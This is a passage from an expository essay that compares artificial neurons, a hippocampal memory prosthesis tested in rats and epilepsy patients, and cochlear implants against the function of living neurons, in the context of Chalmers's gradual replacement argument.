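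The estimates of other settings were much less accurate. The estimated maximum currents for the two sodium gates were 9.7 and 8.9, when the true value for both was 5, yet the model still predicted the chip's voltage closely. The circuit uses the difference between these two currents, so the errors presumably mostly cancelled out. The example shows that quite different internal settings can produce nearly the same voltage trace.

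### How closely the voltage followed the cell

Abu-Hassan and colleagues report agreement of 94 to 97 percent between the predicted and recorded voltages across the 60 current patterns. They calculated agreement by taking the root-mean-square difference between the two voltages, dividing it by the full voltage range and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 94 percent means a typical error of about 9 millivolts on the living cell's voltage scale.

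The spikes matched much less well than the voltage. The spike coincidence factor, which measures how well the timing of two sets of spikes agrees, was 29 and 43 percent in two examples from the hippocampal neuron, and 71 and 56 percent in two examples from the respiratory neuron. The voltage agreement in these same examples was between 94 and 95.5 percent.

Both results are possible because spikes are so short. Suppose a neuron fires five times in a second and each spike is a 100-millivolt pulse lasting one millisecond. A model that matched the voltage perfectly between spikes but missed all five would have a root-mean-square error of about 7 millivolts and still score 95 percent. Neurons influence one another mostly through their spikes, so the lower figures better indicate how a replacement would affect its neighbours.

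Some of the mismatch may come from the living cell. Random voltage fluctuations shift the timing of its spikes, so it does not respond identically even to repeats of the same steady current. But the team chose complex currents partly to avoid this problem, so noise probably does not explain all of the mismatch. When they fitted their equations to a simulated Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which has no noise and only three known types of channel, spike coincidence reached 97 and 91 percent. For the respiratory neuron, the largest errors followed strong negative currents, stronger than any in the part of the recording used for fitting.

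The model did reproduce some slower behaviour. It adapted to a steady current, as the living hippocampal cell did, but stopped adapting when the team removed two slow currents from the equations.

The team made these predictions by solving equations on a computer. The case for the chip therefore rests on the three-channel chip behaving as its equations predicted, and on larger sets of equations of the same kind, with five or six channels, following the living neurons. In the published comparisons, no chip exchanged signals with a living cell, and the team did not remove a neuron from any circuit.

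The model also leaves out most of the cell's shape. In a living brain, most inputs arrive on dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body, and dendrites can generate spikes of their own. Abu-Hassan and colleagues omitted several channels found mainly in dendrites and treated the neuron as a single compartment. They acknowledge that a fuller version would need at least one more compartment.

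The respiratory version of the circuit used an average of 139 nanowatts while firing 240 times a second, or 579 picojoules per spike. The team estimates that an equivalent digital version would need a billion times more power. But 86 billion artificial neurons at 139 nanowatts each would draw about 12 kilowatts, while UMass Amherst estimates that a human brain uses about 20 watts. The comparison is unfair to the circuit, since few neurons fire that fast and the team had not optimized it for low power. Still, anyone replacing large numbers of neurons would have to deal with the heat from the circuits.

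### A neuron that works at biological voltages

The lobster's electronic neuron needed its signals rescaled. To avoid this, Fu, Gao and colleagues, engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, built an artificial neuron whose signals are about as large as a living neuron's (*Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, 2025).

The artificial neuron's main component is a memristor, a device whose resistance depends on the signals it has already received. Fu, Liu and colleagues had developed this type in the same laboratory (*Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, 2020). Under a voltage, silver atoms at one electrode lose electrons and become ions, which drift across a narrow gap and turn back into metal. The metal gradually forms a filament across the gap, and the device suddenly conducts. When the voltage is removed, the filament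 breaks up by itself.

Earlier memristors needed 0.2 to 2 volts to switch. The Amherst device fills the gap between its electrodes with protein nanowires from *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, a bacterium that naturally passes electrons to metals. The nanowires make it easier for silver ions to turn back into metal, which lowers the switching voltage to about 60 millivolts, within the 50 to 120 millivolt range of living neurons' signals.

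The filament also adds up inputs over time, much as a neuron does. Each pulse brings more silver into the gap, and some of it then diffuses away, just as charge leaks through a neuron's membrane. If Q is the amount of silver or charge, both processes roughly follow

dQ/dt = input − kQ

where k is the rate of leakage. Pulses that arrive close together add up, while widely spaced ones partly fade before the next arrives. Fu, Liu and colleagues tested one device for 10,000 switching cycles. That is good for a memristor made of soft material, but a neuron firing once a second would pass that number in less than three hours.

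The 2025 device combines the memristor with a resistor and a capacitor in a circuit that charges, fires, resets and pauses before it can fire again. According to Refractor's *Artificial neuron melds electronics and biology to function like the real thing*, the memristor switches at about 60 millivolts and 1.7 nanoamps. UMass Amherst gives the device's signal as 0.1 volts and says that earlier artificial neurons used ten times the voltage and a hundred times the power. The engineers also added sensors for sodium and dopamine, which alter how the circuit fires. The lobster's electronic neuron did not respond to its chemical surroundings in this way.

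The final experiment used living human heart muscle cells, which, like neurons, produce electrical spikes. The artificial neuron received their signals and responded in real time when the drug norepinephrine changed their activity. Signals ran only from the cells to the device, and the experiment did not involve living neurons, so the device did not replace one.

### Printed neurons and the mouse cerebellum

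A group at Northwestern University sent signals in the opposite direction. The university's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* describes artificial neurons printed on a flexible plastic sheet. The inks contain tiny flakes of molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor, and graphene, a good conductor. They also contain a polymer that other researchers usually burn away after printing, but the group left some of it in place. When current passes through the device, the remaining polymer breaks down unevenly, and the current concentrates in one narrow path.

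Hadke, Klingler and colleagues (2024) explained the switching in an early conference abstract. Heat makes the molybdenum disulphide conduct better, so beyond a certain current the voltage across the device falls abruptly while the current keeps rising. With a few other components, this instability produces spikes. The group measures the complexity, or order, of a spiking pattern by the number of first-order differential equations needed to describe it, and reports patterns of orders one, two and three. The lobster's three-variable electronic neuron would also be third-order. The group can adjust the printed device to produce single spikes, continuous firing or bursts.

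The researchers applied these signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Living neurons fired in response and released transmitter at their synapses. According to Mark Hersam, who led the work, previous artificial neurons made of organic materials spiked too slowly, and those made of metal oxides spiked too fast. The printed neurons matched the timing and duration of spikes in living neurons.

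The reported signals ran only from the printed neurons to the brain tissue, although Northwestern's title uses the word "communicate". The researchers did not report removing any living neuron. An ordinary stimulating electrode can also make neurons fire, so the slice's response is weak evidence that the device could perform a neuron's functions. The match in timing and duration is more informative, but it concerns only the device's output. In Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, Timothée Levi, a bioelectronics researcher who was not involved in the work, says that artificial neurons can so far control living ones only for a short time.

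Other researchers have aimed for a statistical match. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* compares a silver-based memristor neuron with recordings from three cortical areas in awake macaques. By changing the voltage, the temperature or the circuit's time constant, the researchers could make one device imitate the irregular firing in each area. A statistical match is a sensible standard for noisy cells, but a device can match a cell's overall firing pattern and still fire at the wrong moments in response to a particular input.

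### Devices that use chemical signals

The devices described so far do not release neurotransmitters. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *A chemically mediated artificial neuron* (2022), built a device that both detects and releases the transmitter dopamine. A carbon sensor detects the dopamine, and a memristor processes the sensor's signal. A resistor then warms a gel, which releases its own dopamine, according to A*STAR's *A deeper mind machine connection*.

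*Talking to biological neurons like a “native” speaker by an artificial neuron* reports that the device can receive dopamine and send it to a live neuron. It is the clearest example of two-way signalling among these mammalian devices, although it worked alongside living cells and did not replace one. It also handles only one transmitter, and warming a gel to release it is a crude substitute for a synapse. A living neuron makes and recycles its own transmitter, and releases it at particular contacts within about a millisecond of a spike.

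Other groups have built artificial synapses that change with use. Keene, Lubrano and colleagues (2020), in *A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, placed dopamine-releasing cells on an organic transistor. A voltage pulse alone changed the transistor's conductance only briefly, but dopamine from the cells reacted at the device and made the change last. Keene and colleagues could also restore the conductance by imitating the way a natural synapse clears dopamine. Signals passed only from the cells to the transistor.

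Juzekaeva and colleagues connected two living neurons with an artificial synapse. According to *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, the neurons were in slices of rat cortex and had no natural connection. The artificial synapse was an organic memristor. Its resistance was high at first, so spikes in one cell caused only small voltage changes in the other. Repeated activity in the sending cell lowered the resistance, and once it had fallen to about half its original value, the receiving cell fired reliably. The link ran one way and added a connection rather than replacing one, but it reproduced a simple form of learning in which use strengthens a synapse.

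Xi'an Jiaotong University (2025) describes an artificial nerve, built from organic transistors, that restored a conditioned reflex in animals. It can process calcium-ion signals more than 250 times a second. This result sounds closer to replacement, but a reflex can return as long as something carries a signal along the interrupted path, so its recovery does not establish that the artificial part behaves like the neurons that used to carry the signal.

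### What the devices match

| Property | Closest match | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage shape | 94 to 97 percent agreement with rat neurons (Abu-Hassan and colleagues) | Dendrites and the spikes they generate |
| Spike timing | Natural speed and duration (Northwestern University); coincidence of 29 to 71 percent (Abu-Hassan and colleagues) | Reliable firing at the same moments as the living cell |
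| Signal size and energy | Signals of about 0.1 volts and similar energy per spike (Fu, Gao and colleagues) | The same efficiency in a large network |
| Sensitivity to chemicals | Sodium and dopamine sensors (Fu, Gao and colleagues) | Receptors for the many other substances that affect neurons |
| Transmitter release | Dopamine from a heated gel (Wang and colleagues) | Fast release at individual synapses, and a self-renewing supply |
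| Long-term plasticity | Lasting changes in artificial synapses (Keene and colleagues; Juzekaeva and colleagues) | The same ability in an artificial neuron fitted to a living one |
| Growth | None | New branches and connections |
| Gene expression | None | Changes in which proteins the cell makes, including its ion channels |

No single device has all the abilities in the middle column. The circuit that best follows a neuron's voltage cannot detect dopamine, and the device that releases dopamine does not reproduce a particular neuron's firing. Hersam calls combining such devices into fully working circuits "the frontier problem" in the field.

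Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. *An organic artificial cardiomyocyte* (Gao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial heart cell with a fast sodium current and slower calcium and potassium currents that depend on each other. The cell also responds to chemicals and synchronizes with signals from living heart cells, so hardware can combine at least some of these properties. Growth and gene expression are harder to reproduce. Living neurons form and reshape connections as an animal learns, and their activity affects which genes they use. This can change their ion channels over hours or days. An engineer could program a chip to imitate these effects, but would first have to know what the neuron would have done.

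### Why a matching waveform is not enough

A functional isomorph has to match the neuron's response to every possible input, but a voltage recording covers only the inputs that someone tried. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each is either active or silent in a given millisecond, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to test. Current injected into the cell body reduces all this variety to one number. Confidence in a replacement therefore has to come largely from evidence that its equations capture how the neuron works. Abu-Hassan and colleagues provide some, because their model predicted responses to currents that they had not used to fit it. The experiment on mouse cerebellum provides much less, because it tested only how tissue responds to the device.

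If neurons are the right level of description, a chip in an isomorph can have the wrong internal sodium current as long as it always responds to its inputs as the neuron would. But two sets of constants can fit the same recordings equally well and still produce different responses to other inputs, and the errors under strong negative currents suggest that this happens in practice.

An artificial neuron can also match a cell's voltage but produce the wrong output. Two neurons could fire identical spikes, for example, while one releases a transmitter that excites its neighbours and the other releases one that inhibits them. Voltage recordings from the cell body would not distinguish them, but swapping one for the other would reverse the effect on the rest of the circuit.

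Slow changes, like those in the lobster circuit, are a further problem, because engineers cannot tell from ten minutes of recording how a week of learning would alter a neuron. In principle, they could add slower variables, each with its own rule, but they would need much longer recordings to find those rules. Philosophers dispute how closely a replacement must match the original, and the number of slow variables it must include depends on the answer.

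## A computed substitute for part of the hippocampus

Engineers can take over the work of a brain region without copying it neuron by neuron. They record the signals that enter and leave the region, fit equations that turn the inputs into the outputs, and run those equations on a computer. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest, have done this for part of the hippocampus, first in animals and then in people. Their system is a neural prosthesis, an implant that takes over a function of lost or damaged nervous tissue. Unlike the lobster and leech circuits, it has been tested in human subjects, who can describe what they remember.

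### The path from CA3 to CA1

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. People need it to form lasting memories of events, and damage to it can permanently end that ability. Signals arrive from the nearby entorhinal cortex, pass through areas called the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, and leave through the subiculum. In *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, Song, Harway and colleagues (2014) describe this path as a re-encoding, in which short-term memories enter as patterns of spikes and leave in a form suitable for long-term storage. They acknowledge that the nature of the transformation is still largely unclear, and they try to reproduce it without first explaining it.

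The prosthesis records spikes in CA3, computes the spikes that CA1 should produce in response, and stimulates CA1 with that pattern. It therefore substitutes for the connections between the two areas and for the way CA1 cells combine their inputs, but it still needs living CA1 cells, whose axons carry the signal onwards. If disease had killed those cells, engineers would have to stimulate an area further along the path.

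### The MIMO model

Song and colleagues call their model multi-input, multi-output, or MIMO, because it predicts the spikes of several CA1 neurons from those of several CA3 neurons. They divide time into steps of 2 milliseconds, and in each step a neuron either fires (1) or does not (0). Every CA1 neuron has its own equations:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t)

y(t) = 1 if w(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here w is the neuron's voltage before any spike, u is the combined effect of the CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own earlier spikes, and ε is random noise. When w reaches the threshold θ, the output y is a spike. The first two terms are

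u(t) = k₀ + Σₙ Σ_τ k₁⁽ⁿ⁾(τ) xₙ(t−τ) + Σₙ Σ_τ₁ Σ_τ₂ k₂⁽ⁿ⁾(τ₁, τ₂) xₙ(t−τ₁) xₙ(t−τ₂)

a(t) = Σ_τ h(τ) y(t−τ)

where xₙ is the spike train of CA3 neuron *n*, and k₀ is the value of u when there is no input. The functions k₁, k₂ and h are kernels, sets of fitted weights that depend on how long ago a spike occurred. The kernel k₁ gives the effect of a single spike, and k₂ gives the extra effect of a pair.

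Suppose the threshold is 1 and a spike from one CA3 neuron adds 0.4 to the voltage shortly afterwards. Two spikes close together add 0.8, which is not enough to make the CA1 neuron fire. If k₂ adds another 0.3 for that pair, the total is 1.1 and the neuron fires, which a purely additive model would not predict.

The kernels cover the past two seconds, or 1,000 time steps, so k₂ would need about half a million weights for each input. Song and colleagues avoid this by building every kernel from a few smooth curves called Laguerre functions. With three curves, for example, each input needs only three coefficients for k₁ and six for k₂. The fitting procedure also penalizes large coefficients, which removes inputs that contribute little.

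The equations do not represent ion channels or the many inhibitory cells inside CA1. In this version, spikes from different CA3 neurons simply add up, and CA1 neurons have no effect on one another. CA1 also receives fibres directly from the entorhinal cortex, which the device does not record. Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, objects that the model is "hard-wired", that the group fitted it to a single task, and that it leaves out the computations CA3 performs. The group later added a rule that lets the model change with experience, but Cutsuridis considers it far too simple to capture learning at real synapses.

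### Whether the predicted spikes carry the memory

Predicted spikes are useful only if the rest of the brain can use them. Song and colleagues tested this with recordings from two rats performing a memory task. A rat was shown either a left or a right lever and pressed it. The lever then withdrew, and during a delay the rat had to poke its nose into a lighted device on the opposite wall. When both levers appeared, it had to press the one it had not pressed before. Because the correct choice depended on remembering the first lever, the team could test whether the spikes around the first press revealed which lever it was.

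They trained a second model, a decoder, to make this left-or-right judgement from real CA1 spikes. It was right on 100 percent of trials in one rat and 91.3 percent in the other. When they gave the same decoder the CA1 spikes that the MIMO model had predicted from CA3, it was right on 91 and 87.5 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The MIMO model used the same coefficients for left and right trials, so its predictions did not rely on a label for the lever the rat had pressed.

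This is good evidence that the model preserves information the rat needs to remember, but that information is a single choice between two levers. Two firing patterns could indicate the same lever and differ in every other way. The team also recorded only 19 CA1 neurons in one rat and 17 in the other, out of hundreds of thousands in the area.

### Stimulating the rats

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes how the group turned the predictions into stimulation. Each rat had 32 fine wires in its brain, half in CA3 and half in CA1. The computer converted the predicted CA1 spikes into electrical pulses and delivered them through the CA1 wires about 50 milliseconds after recording the CA3 activity.

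In 2011, Berger and colleagues reported the experiment closest to a replacement. They used a drug to suppress transmission in the hippocampus while rats performed the lever task, and stimulation with the model's output restored their performance. Cutsuridis gives success rates of over 90 percent with the device and under 50 percent without it. Those figures do not appear in the text of the 2011 paper, and a rat choosing levers at random would score 50 percent, so the evidence that performance recovered is stronger than the evidence for how much it recovered.

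The group also stimulated nine trained rats with working hippocampi. Stimulation at the moment of the first lever press improved their later choices, but the same stimulation delayed by three seconds had no effect. Patterns from a model with scrambled coefficients did not help either, and sometimes made performance worse. These controls tested whether a burst of current in any pattern might help, for example by making the rats more alert. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, published in February 2026, presents the prosthesis as a way to test whether a pattern of activity causes a memory or merely accompanies it.

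For the replacement argument, however, an improvement in a healthy animal is evidence that the device does not duplicate the connection it replaces. The team had identified a "strong code", the firing pattern typical of trials on which the rat later chose correctly, and could deliver it even when the rat's own CA3 had not produced the corresponding input. A functional isomorph of the CA3–CA1 connection would have responded to a weak input with a weak output, and the rat would have made its usual mistake.

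Deadwyler and colleagues then sent the strong codes of trained rats to the brains of other rats performing the task at the same time. The recipients knew how to use the levers but had never had to remember through a long delay. Stimulation with the donor's pattern improved their performance when the delay rose to between 8 and 16 seconds. Biologists cannot match the cells of two rats' hippocampi one to one, as they can the fourteen pyloric cells of any two lobsters, so the pattern cannot have worked by standing in for particular neurons of the recipient. It presumably conveyed something coarser, such as which side to remember.

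Stimulation also had an effect on the living tissue that lasted after the device was switched off. Five rats received stimulation on 25 to 30 trials in each of 15 sessions. Their performance gradually improved even on trials without stimulation, and rose above that of 20 similarly trained rats that had never been stimulated.

### Trials in people with epilepsy

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Some of these patients agreed to take memory tests while the electrodes were in place. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reported the first human test of the MIMO system. The eight patients' memory scores improved by 35 to 37 percent, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's announcement, *Prosthetic Memory System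 Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). The announcement describes the system as using patients' own memory patterns to help the brain encode and recall, and Hampson spoke of making existing memory work better.

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, extended the work to 25 patients from the same pool. Each patient first performed the task without stimulation so that the team could fit a model to their neurons. In the later test, a picture appeared on a touch screen. The patient touched it and, after a short delay, had to find it among several others. On about two-thirds of the trials, the team stimulated CA1 for four seconds, starting when the picture first appeared. Half of these trials used a pattern from the patient's model, and the other half used a control pattern. At least 15 minutes after the session, the patients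 saw the pictures again, mixed with new ones, and rated the familiarity of each from 0 to 5.

Besides the MIMO model, the team used a memory decoding model, which produces a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. Nine patients received MIMO stimulation, eleven received the fixed patterns, and four received both on the same day. The control for MIMO stimulation was a random pattern, and the control for the decoding model was the pattern for a wrong category.

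In four patients with no history of head injury, the score rose from 66.0 percent without stimulation to 89.7 percent with MIMO patterns, a relative gain of about 36 percent. Random patterns left the score almost unchanged, at 67.5 percent. In patients with impaired memory, MIMO patterns raised the score from 54.9 to 73.1 percent, while random patterns lowered it to 40.3 percent. The pattern of stimulation clearly mattered, although this group had only five patients.

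The average gains reported by Roeder and colleagues do not support the conclusion in their abstract that people with brain injuries benefited more than the others. Across both models, the relative gain was 14.1 percent in people with a serious head injury, 15.8 percent in those with repeated milder injuries and 14.8 percent in those with neither. Memory before the trial made more difference. The twelve patients with impaired memory gained 22 percent, and the twelve without gained 9 percent. The largest improvement, from 51.5 to 75.1 percent, came from three people who had both a serious head injury and impaired memory. Four people with a serious injury but normal memory stayed at about 85 percent, where there was less room to improve. The team also left pictures of buildings out of the analysis because the fixed patterns for that category had consistently lowered performance. Leaving them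 out makes the decoding model look better than it was.

*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) tested the fixed patterns more fully, with mixed results. It tried five categories in 14 patients and had enough data for 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened significantly in five. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Most of the improvements came from six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. But patterns for the wrong category also improved memory in seven combinations, so the patterns were less specific than intended. Each combination had only about six or seven matching stimulation trials, which gave the study roughly a 10 percent chance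 of detecting a real effect of the expected size.

### Recent work

Publications from 2025 and 2026 have mostly clarified what the human results can support. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) complain that other researchers have generalized too much from small trials and have confused MIMO stimulation with ordinary deep brain stimulation. Ordinary deep brain stimulation delivers a stereotyped rhythm that alters the state of a whole network, and at high frequencies in the hippocampus it often impairs memory. Mo and colleagues count only eight patients who have received MIMO stimulation. Roeder and colleagues (2022) list thirteen, possibly including some of those eight, but both numbers are small. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, call memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

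Hardware has also improved. Mo and colleagues describe flexible arrays for rodents that record and stimulate through the same electrodes, with 16 to 32 channels along the path from CA3 to CA1. They argue that a permanent implant would also need on-chip computing that adapts to changes in the recorded signals.

Other groups have pursued memory aids that do not compute a region's output. Cutsuridis describes a system that stimulates the lateral temporal cortex when it detects signs of poor encoding. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026) examined stimulation of this area in 50 people with epilepsy, either triggered by their brain activity or delivered at random. *Closed-loop electrical stimulation prevents focal epilepsy progression and long-term memory impairment* (2025) used stimulation in animals to stop epilepsy from spreading and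 damaging memory, protecting living tissue so that it does not need a substitute.

### Replacing, bypassing and assisting

Researchers use the word "prosthesis" for devices that relate to brain tissue in quite different ways. A device *replaces* tissue if it does the work that the tissue no longer does. It *bypasses* tissue if it carries a signal around a damaged part, which may still be there. It *assists* tissue if it adds to the activity of tissue that still works.

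*Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of an expert meeting, defines a hippocampal prosthesis as a closed-loop system that "bypasses damaged hippocampal region(s)". This definition fits the rats with suppressed transmission fairly well. In the patients, however, the device assisted a hippocampus that remained in place. Although some had impaired memory, they remembered most of the pictures without stimulation. The work also required a functioning hippocampus from the start, because the team fitted each model to the patient's own spikes. Roeder and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this method may fail if memory is badly damaged before anyone can record normal activity.

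*Prostheses for the will* (2014) describes when a true replacement would be needed. In some people with dementia or brain injury, the hippocampus is too damaged for stimulation to help, so a chip would have to re-establish its inputs and outputs. Such a device was hypothetical in 2014, and the human trials since have not tested one.

Even in its assisting role, the device influenced CA1 through very few contacts: the 2024 study used at most 16 channels per patient, in an area with millions of neurons. An electrode also stimulates whatever cells and fibres lie close to it, whereas a synapse acts on one particular cell, so predicting individual spikes well would not be enough to produce them in the brain.

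### Swapping regions instead of cells

Replacing a brain region by region would take far fewer steps than replacing it neuron by neuron, but it weakens the link to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, which covers systems with the same *fine-grained* organization. A computer could give the right CA1 output for every CA3 input through entirely different internal steps. If engineers replaced larger and larger regions this way, the brain's behaviour might stay the same while more and more of its internal organization disappeared. The series could end with a single device that maps sensory input to movement, and the principle would not apply to it. Chalmers's own thought experiment switches up to a tenth of the brain at once, but his silicon circuit preserves the organization of the neurons it copies.

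Errors would also build up from region to region. Suppose that each artificial region passes on a left-or-right signal correctly 90 percent of the time, close to what Song and colleagues achieved, and that the errors are independent. After *n* regions in a row, the accuracy is

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

which gives 82 percent after two regions, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. A device that is good enough to help one region may be far too inaccurate for a series.

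The hippocampus is also a poor place to test for effects on consciousness. People who have lost it on both sides of the brain are awake, hold conversations and describe what they see, although they soon forget it. A philosopher who thinks silicon cannot support experience could therefore accept a perfect artificial hippocampus by holding that experience depends on other parts of the brain. A defender of the gradual replacement argument would need the replacements to continue into those parts.

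### What the patients reported

None of these studies reports asking patients whether remembering felt different. Patients rated each picture's familiarity on a scale from not recognizing it to being certain they had seen it. The rating is a kind of report on their experience, but it doesn't distinguish vividly recalling the moment the picture appeared from simply knowing they had seen it.

The team stimulated CA1 only while patients were first looking at the pictures. When the patients rated the pictures later, the device was idle and they remembered with their own hippocampi. Even if asked better questions, they could have described what it was like to recall a memory that the device had helped to form, but not what it was like to remember by means of the device. The studies do not report whether anyone asked the patients if looking at a picture felt different during stimulation.

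Test scores cannot fill this gap, because they can disagree with what patients report. Cutsuridis mentions that after stimulation of a different structure, the anterior thalamus, people with epilepsy complained of more memory trouble even though tests showed better verbal memory. It is a further question what such reports could prove about consciousness, since a functional isomorph would give the same reports as the original.

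### The six conditions

| Condition | Rats with suppressed transmission | Epilepsy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Partial: the model preserves most left-or-right information, but in a handful of neurons | Weak: the stimulation aims at successful memory, not at what CA1 would have done |
| Two-way coupling | Met: CA3 activity drives the model, which acts on CA1 within about 50 milliseconds | Partial: MIMO patterns depend on the patient's activity, but the fixed patterns do not |
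| Removal | Partial: the drug suppresses transmission but leaves the cells alive | Not met |
| Repetition | Not met | Not met |
| Report | Not met | Partial: conscious adults rate familiarity only |
| Reversal | Partial: the drug can wear off, but the effects of stimulation may remain | Partial: the device switches on and off, but CA1 never stops working |

The entry for coupling in patients depends on how the MIMO system operated, and the descriptions differ. In 2024 Roeder and colleagues wrote that the model calculated each pattern in real time from the patient's neural activity, but in 2022 they wrote that a script "preprogrammed to emulate" the models controlled the stimulation. The script could still have used live recordings. If it did not, the coupling ran only from the device to the brain.

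The rat experiments come closer than the patient studies to the switch that Chalmers imagined, because a drug can disable a living connection without destroying it, and the connection can recover when the drug wears off. But while the drug lasts, it also keeps inputs from affecting the idle cells normally, so, unlike Chalmers's idle circuit, they cannot keep matching the activity of their substitute. The drug also takes much longer than a switch to act and wear off.

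## Cochlear and retinal implants compared with natural hearing and sight

Unlike the epilepsy patients with a memory device, people with implants in the ear or eye can compare what they experience through the device with what they experience unaided. Some have one implanted ear and one normal ear, and others see the centre of a scene through a silicon chip and its edges with their own retina. They can therefore describe what the artificial part adds to their experience.

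### From sound to electrical pulses

The cochlea is a fluid-filled spiral in the inner ear. Thousands of hair cells along it turn vibrations into signals that make nearby nerve cells, the spiral ganglion cells, fire. High notes mainly affect hair cells near the entrance to the spiral and low notes affect those deeper inside, so the brain can tell pitch partly from which ganglion cells are active. Many deaf people have lost hair cells but still have ganglion cells, and a cochlear implant stimulates these directly. *En route to sound coding strategies for optical cochlear implants* and Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne (2025), in *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience*, describe how it works:

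1. A processor outside the head divides the incoming sound into frequency bands, which together cover roughly 200 to 8,000 hertz.
2. It measures the intensity of the sound in each band.
3. It converts each intensity into the strength of a current pulse, which flows first one way and then the other.
4. The implant sends the pulses to its electrodes in turn. The lowest band goes to the deepest electrode and the highest to the one nearest the entrance.

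A cochlear implant is a very coarse substitute for natural hearing. It has 12 to 24 electrodes, while an intact cochlea has 35,000 to 50,000 ganglion cells, according to *Manufacturable 32-Channel Cochlear Electrode Array and Preliminary Assessment of Its Feasibility*. Current from each electrode also spreads to cells that neighbouring electrodes are meant to stimulate. In *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants*, Dorman, Natale and Stohl (2026) put the resulting frequency resolution at about a tenth of normal and say that users can distinguish fewer steps of loudness.

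The electrodes also tend to sit in the wrong places. Each point along the spiral has a natural frequency, and the electrodes do not reach the deepest points, where the frequencies are lowest. In people with a 28-millimetre electrode array, the deepest electrode lies on average where the natural frequency is 410 hertz. With one shorter array, the figure is over 700 hertz. Low sounds therefore reach ganglion cells that normally signal higher ones.

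Most cochlear implant users nevertheless understand speech. *Magnetic stimulation allows focal activation of the mouse cochlea* reports that they correctly repeat about 65 percent of single-syllable words in quiet, but that they struggle in noise and most cannot enjoy music.

### Matching the implant with the normal ear

Nobody else can hear what an implant user hears, and users who are deaf in both ears can compare it only with their memories. Since 2008, surgeons have also given implants to people who are deaf in one ear, and Michael Dorman's group at Arizona State University has spent more than a decade testing them. A cable sends a clean recorded sentence to the implant. The experimenter plays an altered version to the normal ear and adjusts it as the listener directs until the two sound alike. The listener then rates the similarity out of 10, where 10 is a perfect match.

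The group began with vocoders, which researchers had long used to demonstrate the sound of an implant. A vocoder carries out the first two steps described above, then uses the intensities to control bands of noise or pure tones. Dennison, Berg and colleagues (2026) report in *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* that, in a 2017 study of eight listeners, the noise version scored an average of 1.7 out of 10 and the tone version 2.9. The implant's signal processing was therefore a poor guide to how it sounded. Sound entering a normal ear and current from an electrode make the auditory nerve fire in different patterns, even if both carry the same band intensities, so this result does not mean that silicon added some quality of its own.

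Altered natural speech worked much better. The group's first patient, who had lost hearing in one ear as a child, said her implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door or with a hand over their mouth. She matched its sound to speech containing only frequencies from 400 to 1,000 hertz, with a slight sweeping effect. In a later study of fourteen people, the average match was 8.8, and each match needed 3.4 kinds of alteration on average.

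*Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant* (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2024) then examined the best matches, using ten people selected from a sample of 30 because their ratings were 9.5 or higher. All ten had the 28-millimetre array.

| Alteration to the speech in the normal ear | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| Removing high or low frequencies, or both | 9 |
| Blurring the peaks in the sound spectrum | 7 |
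| Raising or lowering the voice's pitch | 6 |
| Flattening its intonation | 5 |
| Adding a metallic quality | 3 |
| Shifting the resonances of the vocal tract | 2 |
| Adding a sweeping effect | 1 |
| Mixing in a tone vocoder | 1 |

About half of the ten chose a narrow range of frequencies, usually with a good deal of blurring, which makes speech sound muffled. The others chose a wider range and often little or no blurring. The same type of implant can therefore sound quite different to different people.

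Two of the ten gave a perfect 10. Dorman and colleagues suggest that such scores may be rare because their software lacks some necessary alterations, or because electrical stimulation produces qualities that no sound in a normal ear can reproduce. Some evidence supports the first explanation. A professional sound engineer with an implant used music software to reach a 10 for three voices. She needed effects that the group's software lacked, including a constant hum at 174 hertz.

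To check how close a match rated 9.5 was, the group asked people with two normal ears to match deliberately distorted speech in the same way. This time the researchers could hear both the target and the match, and they judged that most matches rated 9.5 or higher were close to the target.

However, a good match for one sentence may not hold for others. Kopsch and colleagues tested 15 people with another manufacturer's implant, and Dennison and colleagues report that the participants' average match was 9.7. The same settings scored only about 8.4 to 8.9 on new sentences. Dennison and colleagues also tested music with eleven participants. Speech matches averaged 9.3, but music matches averaged 6.7 and ranged from 0 to 9.5.

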